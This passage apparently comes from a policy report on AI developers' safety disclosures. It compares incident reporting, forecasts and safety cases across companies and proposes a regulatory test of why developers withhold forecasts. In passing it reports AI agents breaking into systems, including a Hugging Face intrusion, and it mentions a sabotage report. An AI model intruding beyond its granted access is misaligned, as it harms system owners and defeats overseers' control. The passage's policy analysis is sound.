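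The incident column is the strongest evidence against legal exposure as a general explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing accounts of their agents' break-ins. OpenAI perhaps had little to gain from silence, because outsiders had already discovered the Hugging Face intrusion, but Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old records. Anthropic had reason to expect some leniency because OpenAI had published first, but it still took a legal risk it could have avoided.

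Every company in the table has a mark for incident reporting because the law requires it. Incident reporting is the only proposal that is compulsory for all of these companies, and the only one with a full column. However, legal requirements produce only what the law specifies. California's narrow definition of an incident left out the most informative incidents of 2026, and China's rules have not led DeepSeek to publish its tests for catastrophic risks. Legal requirements also don't explain most of the voluntary marks, including those for Anthropic's first sabotage report and the GPT-4 forecasts.

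Those marks are concentrated in very few companies, and none of the four causes explains why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for every mark for forecasts, shared metrics and safety cases, although Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI face much the same costs, competitors and laws. The White House study found a similar divide, with the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaging 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Membership may encourage better practice, but companies that already cared about safety, or about their reputation for it, were also more likely to join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks well before the others, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

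Cost and compulsion explain little about whether developers adopt forecasts, but a regulator could test whether secrecy or legal exposure matters more. It could first invite developers to file sealed forecasts that competitors would never see. If they accepted, secrecy was probably the main obstacle. If they refused, the regulator could add a guarantee that nobody could use the forecasts in court. Accepting only after that guarantee would show that liability was the problem, while developers that still refused might just not want their predictions scored.
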